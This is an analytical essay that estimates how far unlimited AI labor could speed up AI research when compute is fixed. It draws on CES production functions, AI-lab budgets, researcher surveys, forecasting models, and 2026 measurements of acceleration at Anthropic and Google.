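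Newer figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026, before a planned sale of shares. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, the filing shows that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Of that $8.95 billion, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the cost of serving free users at no more than $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

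R&D World puts Anthropic's total research and development spending in the same six months at $9.74 billion. If that total includes all of the $5.93 billion spent on compute, compute's share was about 0.61. Tom's Hardware reports that research and development spending had grown about fivefold in a year, and the compute part also grew about fivefold, so the share hardly changed. Cobb-Douglas predicts a constant share, but so does any other value of ρ if compute and effective labor grew at similar rates. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how fast its effective labor grew once AI systems were writing much of its code.

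The compute share of 0.61 could easily be wrong by 0.1 or more, because the accounts don't divide spending the way the CES formula does. At ρ = −0.2, a share of 0.61 gives a ceiling of 12. The $5.93 billion spent on compute includes final training runs, which produce a product rather than research. If those runs took a tenth of the money, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, excluding them would raise the ceiling to 15. The $5.93 billion also includes the compute that runs Claude for Anthropic's own researchers, which counts as labor in the formula. If that compute made up a quarter of the spending, reclassifying it would lower the compute share to 0.46 and raise the ceiling to 50.

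Few people outside the laboratories know how large this last correction should be. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, but they quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Even if that share started tiny, 2026 budgets may need a much larger correction than 2024 budgets.

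The remaining $3.8 billion of Anthropic's research spending also covers more than researchers' pay. If $3 billion of it was pay and the other $0.8 billion went to neither labor nor compute, the share would be 0.66 and the ceiling about 8.

The ceiling depends heavily on what counts as research compute, as OpenAI's 2024 spending shows. The Information reported about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which gives a compute share of 0.59. But Epoch AI's estimate for the same year implies about $4.5 billion of development compute, excluding the final training runs. Counting all of that as research compute raises the share to 0.87 and lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 14 to 2.

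### What researchers think the inputs are worth

People who judge the inputs by how much they would speed up research tend to arrive at a lower share for compute. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, cites Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula for the pace of research and development:

pace = (labor)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

The exponents are output elasticities and add up to 1, so compute's share is 0.45. The formula is Cobb-Douglas, so it puts no ceiling on the speedup from more cognitive labor. To calculate a ceiling, we have to treat 0.45 as compute's share at today's mix of inputs and take a negative ρ from another source.

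A commenter on an early version of Whitfill and Wu's paper guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by 1.18. The elasticities are log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 for labor and log₂ 1.18 = 0.239 for compute. Their sum, the parallelization exponent λ, is 0.824, which is below 1 and so suggests some duplicated work. Compute's share of the sum is 0.239/0.824, or 0.29.

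The table compares these judgments with the budgets, using ρ = −0.2 throughout.

| Basis for the estimate | Compute's share | Ceiling | Effort with 1,000× labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter's guess for Anthropic | 0.29 | 490 | 44 |
| Greenblatt's exponents | 0.45 | 54 | 14 |
| OpenAI 2024, research compute as The Information reported it | 0.59 | 14 | 6.3 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 0.61 | 12 | 5.6 |
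| Ho and Whitfill's assumption | 0.67 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 0.72 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 0.75 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI 2024, all development compute | 0.87 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Forecasters who agree on ρ could therefore disagree about the ceiling on the speedup by a factor of more than 100. If compute's share is 0.75, unlimited labor would speed up research about as much as Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing suggested. If the share is 0.29, unlimited labor would be equivalent to several hundred times today's research effort. With 1,000 times today's labor instead of unlimited labor, the two speedups would still differ by a factor of 16.

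### Why budgets and judgments disagree

If the commenter's guess is right, doubling labor is worth about 2.4 times as much as doubling compute. According to The Information, OpenAI spent only 0.7 times as much on salaries as on research compute, so the last dollar spent on researchers would have produced 3.5 times as much research as the last dollar spent on chips. A laboratory that noticed such a gap would keep hiring until it closed, unless something prevented it. The commenter, using a lower estimate of relative labor costs, put the gap at a factor of nine and concluded that one of the paper's assumptions must be wrong.

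A shortage of good researchers might keep AI companies from hiring more of them. When people estimate how much twice as many researchers would speed up research, they probably imagine new researchers who are as able as the current staff, know the company's code and can start at once. Companies can rarely hire such people, so their budgets understate what such researchers would be worth. Copies of an AI system that matched current staff wouldn't have this problem, so people's estimates are a better guide than budgets to the effect of unlimited AI labor, if people can make them accurately.

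Chips are also scarce, which raises compute's true share. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment." Anthropic uses the same chips for research and for customers, so each chip it uses for research has to be worth at least the sales Anthropic gives up, which may be well above the chip's rental price. If research compute was worth 1.5 times its cost in early 2026, its share was 0.70 rather than 0.61, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 12 to 6.

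Timing is another source of error, because Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Someone who guesses the effect of doubling compute tomorrow, with current projects and staff, will give a lower figure than a manager who had a year to plan for it.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company's budget reflects its beliefs about what each input adds, even when the company doesn't minimize its costs perfectly. Those beliefs are also judgments, but they come from managers who know their laboratories and lose money if they are wrong. The commenter's figures are one person's guess about a company's internal returns, and Greenblatt's exponents are explicitly rough. I would therefore give the budgets more weight, but lower compute's share somewhat because some compute spending pays for AI labor and because hiring is difficult. A compute share between 0.45 and 0.65 seems reasonable,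 which at ρ = −0.2 still leaves the ceiling anywhere from 9 to 54.

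## Researchers' judgments and forecasting models

Company budgets give a rough value for compute's share, α, but they leave ρ almost undetermined. Forecasters can estimate ρ in another way, by asking people who do AI research how much faster it could go with unlimited labor and today's compute. If the answer is a speedup of S, the ceiling formula gives

ρ = ln α / ln S

A ceiling of 10 implies ρ = −0.30 if α is 0.5, but only −0.125 if α is 0.75.

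| Judged ceiling, S | ρ if α = 0.45 | ρ if α = 0.5 | ρ if α = 0.65 | ρ if α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.50 | −0.43 | −0.27 | −0.18 |
| 10 | −0.35 | −0.30 | −0.19 | −0.125 |
| 30 | −0.23 | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.085 |
| 100 | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

A rough guess about S is enough to estimate ρ fairly closely, because raising S from 10 to 100 only halves ρ. But S is already the ceiling, so the inferred ρ is useful mainly for predicting the effect of a finite amount of labor, where the share α matters again. Suppose two forecasters both expect a ceiling of 10, one with α = 0.5 and the other with α = 0.75. With 1,000 times today's labor, the first expects research to run 6.8 times as fast as today and the second only 3.5 times.

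### Davidson's case against low ceilings

Davidson's preferred range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, rests partly on this method. In Forethought's post, he asks how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers arrived at today's laboratories. He rejects ceilings on this speed-up below 10 and finds any ceiling below 30 somewhat implausible. The second judgment counts against a ρ below −0.2 if α is 0.5.

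Davidson's reasons come from conversations with AI researchers and from considering what abundant labor could do with fixed chips. The new workforce could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, design more informative ones, come up with much better ideas and optimize every layer of the software. He doesn't estimate how much each would contribute.

Gains of this kind multiply, so a tenfold speedup is easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose early stopping halves the compute an experiment needs, faster code halves it again, and better design doubles what researchers learn from each run. Research is then eight times as productive with the same chips, and better ideas would have to add only another 25% to make it ten.

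Some of the gains overlap, though. A lab can't save compute by stopping a bad run early if better judgment already kept it from starting that run. Other gains are small because little waste remains. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code already running at 50% efficiency can improve at most twofold.

Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, and he thinks someone should explore that position. The sceptic could grant that AI researchers would find many improvements and still defend a low ceiling by showing that laboratories already do most of what Davidson lists, or that the improvements overlap so much that together they give only a factor of five.

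The plausibility of Davidson's own forecast depends largely on the assumed ceiling on the pace of progress. He gives a 10–40% chance to a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, such an explosion requires an average pace at least 10.5 times today's. Anyone who puts the ceiling below 10 must therefore rule it out. A ceiling of 20 would allow it only if research averaged more than half its maximum speed over the year.

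### Interviews and surveys

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each with the employee's skills and 30 times the thinking speed, for 900 times the labor in total. In this scenario, the company had enough extra compute to run the copies, and its compute for experiments and training kept growing at the usual rate. The interviewees estimated how quickly the company would make the progress that normally takes three, ten or thirty years.

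The researchers expected AI progress to be between 2 and 20 times as fast, but stressed how unsure they were. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said experiments were already queued for compute, so more labor would not bring an enormous speedup.

The researchers disagreed most about experiment design, which is central to Davidson's argument. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could choose. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so an AI workforce might gain a lot by running more like them. The researchers saw more room for improvement on bugs in small experiments, where coding takes most of the time, than in large ones, which teams usually debug at small scale first. They also named work that needs little compute, such as writing better prompts and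 fine-tuning specialized models.

Forethought's later paper on the speed of a software intelligence explosion gives a geometric mean of 5 for the interviewees' estimates of the total speedup. When the interviewers asked about each source of speedup separately, the answers combined to a geometric mean of 14, almost three times as high. People may overlook some gains when they estimate a total, or count overlapping gains twice when they estimate the parts.

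With a few more assumptions, the overall figure of 5 implies a value of ρ. If software supplied half of earlier progress and compute keeps growing as usual, software has to improve 9 times as fast to reach that figure. (Forethought's figure of 10 leaves out the contribution from compute.) With α = 0.5 and no duplicated work, getting a factor of 9 from 900 times the labor implies ρ = −0.23 and a ceiling of 21. If the extra copies duplicate one another's work, with an exponent of 0.6 on their number, the company has only about 230 times the effective labor. That labor must be more productive to give the same factor of 9, so ρ rises to about −0.145 and the ceiling to about 120.

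The individual answers cover almost every position in the debate. An overall speedup of 2 implies a ceiling of just over 3. An overall speedup of 20 requires software to improve 39 times as fast. That is more than Cobb-Douglas allows at α = 0.5, so it implies that labor and compute are substitutes.

These conversions are also rough because the interviewers never asked about fixed compute. Growing compute would raise the ceiling during the years the researchers had in mind, while harder ideas would slow progress. The interviewers found all five researchers through their own professional networks and believe the answers best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

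Davidson also cites a survey of eight AI researchers by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The researchers compared a company whose staff were all as good as its median employee with one whose staff were all as good as its top employee. Their median estimate was that the second company would progress six times as fast.

The CES formula is hard to reconcile with this answer if better researchers only add to L. With α = 0.5, a sixfold speedup is impossible unless ρ is above −0.39. Even at ρ = −0.2, that speedup takes 100 times the labor, so one top employee would have to do the work of 100 median ones. More plausibly, top researchers also learn more from each experiment, which raises the maximum speedup. The survey therefore supports Davidson's view that smarter researchers would speed up progress a lot, but it is weaker evidence for his range of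 ρ.

Researchers can also say what they would lose if they had less compute. According to Forethought, the interviews for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, found that researchers expected to work 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. If research effort falls to 0.6 when K falls to 0.1, the CES formula gives

α = (0.6^ρ − 1) / (0.1^ρ − 1)

The answer doesn't determine ρ, but it fixes compute's share for each value of ρ, and with it the ceiling.

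| ρ | Compute's share | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.18 | 4,800 |
| −0.4 | 0.15 | 115 |
| −1 | 0.07 | 13.5 |

The ceiling is above 10 even when compute and labor are strong complements, because researchers who lose only 40% of their speed can't depend much on compute. But these shares are far below the 0.45 to 0.65 estimated from budgets. With a share of 0.5, a 90% cut in compute would slow research by at least 68%. The researchers may have pictured a short period in which they could switch to work that needs few experiments, or a cut to their own compute while colleagues kept theirs. If a whole laboratory had only a tenth of its compute, its research would probably slow down by more than 40%.

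Forecasts of when AI progress will accelerate are weaker evidence about the ceiling. In a pilot study by METR (2025), experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, gave 8%. A low figure could mean that forecasters expect a low ceiling, or only that they doubt AI will automate research by then.

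### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed use of such judgments is in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model combines coding labor and experiment compute in a CES function to calculate experiment throughput. It then multiplies throughput by research taste, the value researchers get from each experiment, to calculate research effort.

Before combining the two inputs, the model raises coding labor to the power 0.5 and compute to the power 0.65, because both have diminishing returns. The median ρ is −0.155 (σ = 0.87), which lies inside Davidson's preferred range. METR (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's treatment of labor and compute as similar to Cobb-Douglas.

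The forecasters chose the parameters of this function by judging how fast human researchers would progress in extreme cases, such as unlimited coding labor or ten times more or less compute. The AI Futures Project says that many of the model's values are intuitive guesses. For unlimited coding labor, the 90% range is 2 to 201 times the present pace.

The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 20. Taking 20 as the ceiling and −0.155 as ρ gives the weight on compute:

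α = 20^(−0.155) = 0.63

The weight on coding labor is then 0.37, so unlimited compute with today's coders would raise throughput about 600-fold. On these values, compute limits research much more than coding does. A laboratory with a tenth of its compute would lose 62% of its throughput, compared with the 40% loss of speed in the *AI 2027* interviews.

The exponent of 0.5 on coding labor doesn't change the ceiling, but it puts the ceiling almost out of reach.

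| Coding labor | Experiment throughput |
|---|---|
| 1× | 1 |
| 1,000× | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000× | 6.1 |
| unlimited | 20 |

Reaching half the ceiling would take almost two billion times today's coding labor. A Cobb-Douglas function with the same weights and exponents gives 3.6 at 1,000 times the labor, close to the model's 2.9. METR's description is therefore fair for the amounts of labor a laboratory might soon have. At those amounts, the assumption about duplicated work limits throughput much more than complementarity does.

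The ceiling of 20 also applies only to coding. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one, so replacing median taste with 99.9th-percentile taste would raise the ceiling on research effort from 20 to 74. AI taste can keep improving beyond the human range until it approaches a separate limit. The model's estimate of how fast research could go with unlimited labor therefore depends on how good the labor is.

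Taste also determines whether the model produces an explosion. In the median case, if only taste improved, each doubling of the research speedup would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster instead. These results depend on how quickly AI taste improves, how much better the best researchers are than typical ones, and how fast ideas get harder to find.

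Experiment compute still matters to the forecasts. The project's earlier model left it out, and including it delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about a year. A low ceiling on coding can also lengthen the time between fully automated coding and superintelligence to more than six and a half years. The forecast therefore depends on a judgment about the ceiling, and the range of that judgment spans a factor of 100.

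### Ceilings in three other models

The simulations in Forethought's paper, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, hold compute fixed but set no upper limit on the pace of research. They begin when a company gets the workforce from the interviews, with 30 fast copies of each researcher. Software progress initially speeds up by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Davidson and Houlden chose this range after comparing several estimates, including 10 and 28 from the two sets of interview answers, 21 from the *AI 2027* interviews and 15 from a Cobb-Douglas calculation. They chose a lower median than most of these because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements by then.

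The simulations combine labor and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function and cap software efficiency at between 10^6 and 10^16 times its starting level. Progress eventually slows because each further improvement takes more research as software approaches the cap. The cap applies to total improvement, so even a laboratory far below it could be short of compute.

In about 60% of the simulations, more than three years of overall AI progress happen within one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years do. Software supplies only half of normal progress, so with compute fixed, it would have to improve at an average of 6 times its usual pace to produce three years of progress in one year, and 20 times to produce ten. A CES ceiling below 6 times the usual pace would rule out both outcomes, while one between 6 and 20 times would rule out only the ten-year outcome.

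With α = 0.5, those thresholds correspond to ρ = −0.39 and ρ = −0.23, so the manufacturing figure of about −0.4 would rule out even the milder outcome. Davidson's preferred range allows both, but at ρ = −0.2 the milder outcome takes about 100 times today's labor, while a 20-fold pace takes about 100,000 times. The 20% figure is therefore more sensitive to the Cobb-Douglas assumption than the 60% figure.

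Cunningham and colleagues ask, without choosing a production function, whether a small improvement in AI would currently cause enough extra research to keep progress accelerating. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. From past models, they estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency grow at the same rate, so each point on the index must raise research effort by at least about 15% for acceleration to sustain itself.

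For comparison, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup from AI after the index rose 16 points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is too weak for now but has been getting stronger.

Their calculation has no ceiling because it describes only small changes from the present. How strongly labor and compute complement each other determines how quickly the effect of each point fades. Suppose each point currently raised research effort by 30%, twice the 15% threshold, by making AI labor more productive. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the effect would fall to 15% once effective labor had grown 243-fold. With ρ = −0.4, it would take only 16-fold growth. A laboratory could therefore pass the 15% test today, and its acceleration could still end early.

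*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 paper by Karthik Tadepalli, does contain a ceiling, but scarce human labor causes it. If AI can do a fraction m of the paper's complementary research tasks, unlimited AI labor would raise research effort above what people could do alone by a factor of

(1 − m)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which the paper sets at 0.61. The ceiling is about 6 if AI can do half the tasks, about 370 if it can do 90%, and more than 100,000 if it can do 99%. This ceiling rises as AI learns new tasks, but a ceiling from fixed compute would remain even if AI could do every task.

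An explosion in this model requires AI to become both more capable and more efficient. More capable systems raise the limit set by human ability, and more efficient ones supply the labor needed to get close to that limit. Both improve fast enough in 49% of the paper's simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80%. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while σ accounts for 2%.

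The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so the 2% doesn't show that complementarity between labor and compute hardly matters. The paper defines an explosion as growth that keeps accelerating for as long as technology improves. If experiments were a complement to labor, a fixed number of them would rule this out, so including them would cut the share of simulations with an explosion from 49% to zero.

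## Speedups measured at AI companies in 2026

By 2026, AI systems did enough of the work at some AI companies to change how fast research went, so forecasters could start to measure speedups as well as guess at them. An observed speedup can't determine ρ, but it can rule out low ceilings. Suppose a laboratory's research compute stays the same while extra labor raises research effort S-fold. The ceiling can't be lower than a level the laboratory has already reached, so

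α^(1/ρ) ≥ S

For complements, ln α and ρ are both negative, and taking logarithms gives

|ρ| ≤ |ln α| / ln S

If labor alone has doubled research effort, ρ can't be below −1 at α = 0.5, or below about −0.42 at α = 0.75. But a small speedup isn't evidence of a low ceiling, because labor may not have grown much.

The α in this bound is compute's share before the speedup. Suppose a laboratory doubles its research effort and compute's share is then 0.61. With ρ = −1, the share would have been about 0.31 beforehand and the ceiling about 3.3, which is consistent with a doubling. A share measured after the speedup is compatible with any negative ρ, because it reflects only how much further speedup is possible.

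Companies usually measure the pace of progress rather than research effort. If the parallelization exponent λ is 0.5, doubling the pace requires four times the effort, which tightens the limits on ρ to −0.5 and −0.21. Growth in compute loosens these limits because the ceiling rises in proportion to compute. If research compute has grown k-fold, an observed speedup of S implies only that the original ceiling was at least S/k.

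### What eight times the code implies

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a July METR note, Kwa worked out what the figure might mean for research.

He divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, and assumes each took half of her time before AI. If the two combine in a Cobb-Douglas function and AI helps only with coding, writing eight times as much code multiplies her output by 8^0.5, or 2.83. Greenblatt's rough exponents are 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, so with compute unchanged, this gain in labor multiplies research speed by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77.

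If coding and other work were perfect complements, Anthropic could not have produced eight times the code. Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day on each, and every hour of other work needs a fixed amount of code. Even if coding became instantaneous, she could only double her other work, from four hours to eight, and would need only twice the code. If the two were weaker complements, she could produce eight times the code, but only if coding became extremely fast. Kwa calculated the coding speedup required for several values of σ, here the elasticity between coding and other research work.

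| σ between coding and other work | Coding speedup needed | Time now spent coding | Researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 0.7 | 12.5× | 32% | 2.80× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

Kwa thinks it is reasonable to assume that AI speeds up coding less than 23-fold and that Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17% of their time coding. These assumptions imply that σ is at least 0.5. The last column hardly changes because a low σ requires an enormous coding speedup, which frees a lot of time for other work.

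This σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work, which are both parts of L. It determines how much L grows when coding gets faster, and is unrelated to how easily labor replaces compute. A second elasticity, between labor and compute, determines how much a larger L raises research effort with the same chips. With α = 0.45, 2.83 times the labor raises research effort 1.77-fold under Cobb-Douglas, 1.68-fold at ρ = −0.4 and 1.55-fold at ρ = −1. Kwa's 1.77 comes from the Cobb-Douglas version, which assumes ρ = 0, so using it to argue that ρ is near zero would be circular.

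Some of the new code may also be worth less than the old. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as an uncertain central estimate, which reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. He separately adjusts for AI helping most with low-stakes code, and with both corrections he estimates that researchers produce 1.84 to 2.08 times as much as before. People also ask AI, perhaps partly for fun, for things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page showing how a project's tasks depend on one another.

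Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code, 1.6 times the researcher output and 1.3 times the research speed. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's figure for researcher output would rise from 2.83 to 3.22 times. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, which gives 1.66 times the research speed.

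Kwa also shows that a speedup partly due to growth in compute could easily be credited to labor alone. If compute grows eightfold over two years and researcher output rises 3.52-fold, Greenblatt's exponents give 5.1 times the research effort, with a factor of 2 from labor and 2.5 from compute. A forecaster who credited the whole 5.1 to labor would reject any ρ below −0.43 at α = 0.5. But because compute grows more than research effort in this example, the total alone doesn't rule out any value of ρ.

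### Anthropic's pace of progress

Forecasters need a measured change in the pace of research to set a bound. Anthropic has tracked this change because its safety policy sets a threshold for it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

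Kwa notes that in April the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report released with the model, put AI's contribution "well short of" a sustained doubling. It said the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed that threshold.

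Two later system cards gave lower figures of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. These figures don't form a clean trend because they come from different models and methods.

METR made the most thorough measurement. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this figure exceeds the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Overall, METR judged the pace to be about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would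 not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

Different analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, and AI performance on these may improve faster than research judgment does. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.

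METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the present acceleration to AI. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Outsiders can't check METR's 80% estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

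If AI supplied 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, it raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. Training compute grew at its earlier rate, so the whole gain came from software. If software normally supplies half of progress, software must have improved 1 + 0.8/0.5 = 2.6 times as fast as before. The next table repeats this calculation for METR's range and gives the lowest ρ consistent with each result, assuming no duplicated work and no unusual growth in research compute.

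| Overall pace | Software speedup from AI | Lowest ρ if α = 0.5 | Lowest ρ if α = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.5× | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| 1.4× | 1.6× | −1.4 | −0.87 |
| 2× | 2.6× | −0.73 | −0.45 |
| 3× | 4.2× | −0.48 | −0.30 |

METR's central estimate is hard to reconcile with the elasticities measured in single factories, which imply a ρ of −1 or lower, but it is compatible with the figure of about −0.43 for American manufacturing as a whole. The low end of METR's range is also compatible with most of the single-factory figures if α = 0.5.

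### How much labor the speedup took

Cotra works backward from the speedup to the increase in labor needed to produce it. She assumes that software improved two to three times as fast as before, and that labor and experiments matter about equally in a Cobb-Douglas function. The labor increase is then the square of the speedup, or four- to ninefold. If compute and labor are complements, the same speedup requires a larger increase in labor.

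| ρ | Labor for 2× software | Labor for 3× software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4× | 9× |
| −0.2 | 4.5× | 12× |
| −0.4 | 5.2× | 22× |
| −0.6 | 6.7× | 270× |
| −1 | no finite amount | impossible |

The software speedup and the increase in labor together determine ρ in this table, but the only direct figures on labor are self-reports. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If this means 12 times as much labor, a threefold software speedup implies a ρ of about −0.2 and a ceiling of 32, while a twofold speedup implies a ρ of −0.83 and a ceiling of 2.3.

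METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR had already asked for such surveys to use larger samples, different framing and more detailed answer options. People can even mistake a slowdown for a speedup. Kwa recalls that developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

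Cotra adds that a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labor increase by October must have exceeded what the doubling took at first. She guesses it was tenfold. This effect also tightens the bound on ρ. Suppose software progress ran at three times its usual pace for a full year. Algorithms that normally improve threefold would have improved 27-fold, making them nine times better than on the old trend. With φ = 0.75, Forethought's median value, the next improvement would then be 9^0.25 = 1.7 times as hard, and tripling the pace would take 5.2 times the usual research effort. If labor supplied that entire increase, ρ can't be below −0.42 at α = 0.5, which is almost exactly the manufacturing figure. But a full year at triple pace, with AI responsible for the whole speedup, is close to the most favorable reading of METR's results.

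### Growth in research compute

METR's finding about training compute doesn't establish how fast compute for experiments grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more research compute. Accounting for this lowers his estimate of AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to below 50%. Greenblatt's exponents roughly explain the lower figure. If labor and research compute rise by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain measured in logarithms, and 55% of 80% is 44%.

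When labor and compute grow in the same proportion, research effort grows in that proportion too, whatever ρ is. S/k is then 1, so the speedup places no limit on ρ or, therefore, on the ceiling.

Tadepalli's case starts from an incentive, which can't establish how much compute Anthropic added. Anthropic's filing for its share sale shows that its research compute spending grew about fivefold in the year to mid-2026. But only growth beyond the earlier trend would explain an acceleration, and some of that spending went to running AI researchers, which counts as labor. Until Anthropic publishes its experiment compute separately, the limits in the METR table are best read as those that would hold if that compute had stayed on trend.

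METR also saw no sign that a shortage of experiment compute would stop further progress within 12 months, though it was not confident and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times. This mildly supports a high ceiling on the speedup. But Anthropic expects to keep adding chips, and a lab that adds chips can avoid a bottleneck even when ρ is strongly negative.

### Google's report and Naam's doubts

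By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report that Google published with its new model in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind. It found that AI was automating some components while people remained involved. With S close to 1, the bound excludes nothing. The result is not evidence for a low ceiling either, because the people still needed in every project could limit research long before compute does.

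Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, made a broader skeptical case in September, before METR's report appeared. He estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Much of his evidence concerns how little AI can do alone. Without human help, OpenAI's models succeeded on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their time horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, was only about 15 minutes. He extrapolates that a recent OpenAI model has a horizon of about four hours on METR's coding benchmark, some 16 times as long. He also points out that Anthropic's chart of its own research shows AI collaborating on or leading over 90% of tasks but completing none autonomously.

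These observations concern the quality of AI labor, not the effect of fixed compute. Someone could accept all of them and still believe in a ceiling of 1,000, but would expect research to take longer to approach it. The observations also fit METR's findings better than the headlines suggest. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up their research mainly by assisting them, and a doubling achieved that way wouldn't necessarily sustain itself.

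### Tracking what compute is worth

A laboratory could locate its ceiling by measuring how much an extra chip helps, and repeating the measurement as AI labor grows. Compute's share at any moment is

s = α × (K/F)^ρ

where K and F are multiples of their starting levels. If the share moves from s₀ to s₁ while compute grows k-fold and research effort S-fold, then

ρ = ln(s₁/s₀) / ln(k/S)

The amount of labor no longer appears in the formula, which helps because nobody knows how to count it. Suppose compute is fixed, its share starts at 0.50, and AI labor doubles research effort. Compute's share would then rise to 0.54 if ρ is −0.1, 0.57 if ρ is −0.2, 0.66 if ρ is −0.4, and 0.87 if ρ is −0.8.

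The laboratory could measure the share by giving some teams 20% more or less compute, in a small version of the randomized experiment that Cunningham and colleagues suggested. It could also estimate ρ by repeating the experiment after AI labor has grown, if it has measured the change in research effort. If effort and compute have grown equally, k/S is 1 and the formula fails, so a company that buys chips as fast as its research accelerates would have to keep some teams at their old level of compute.

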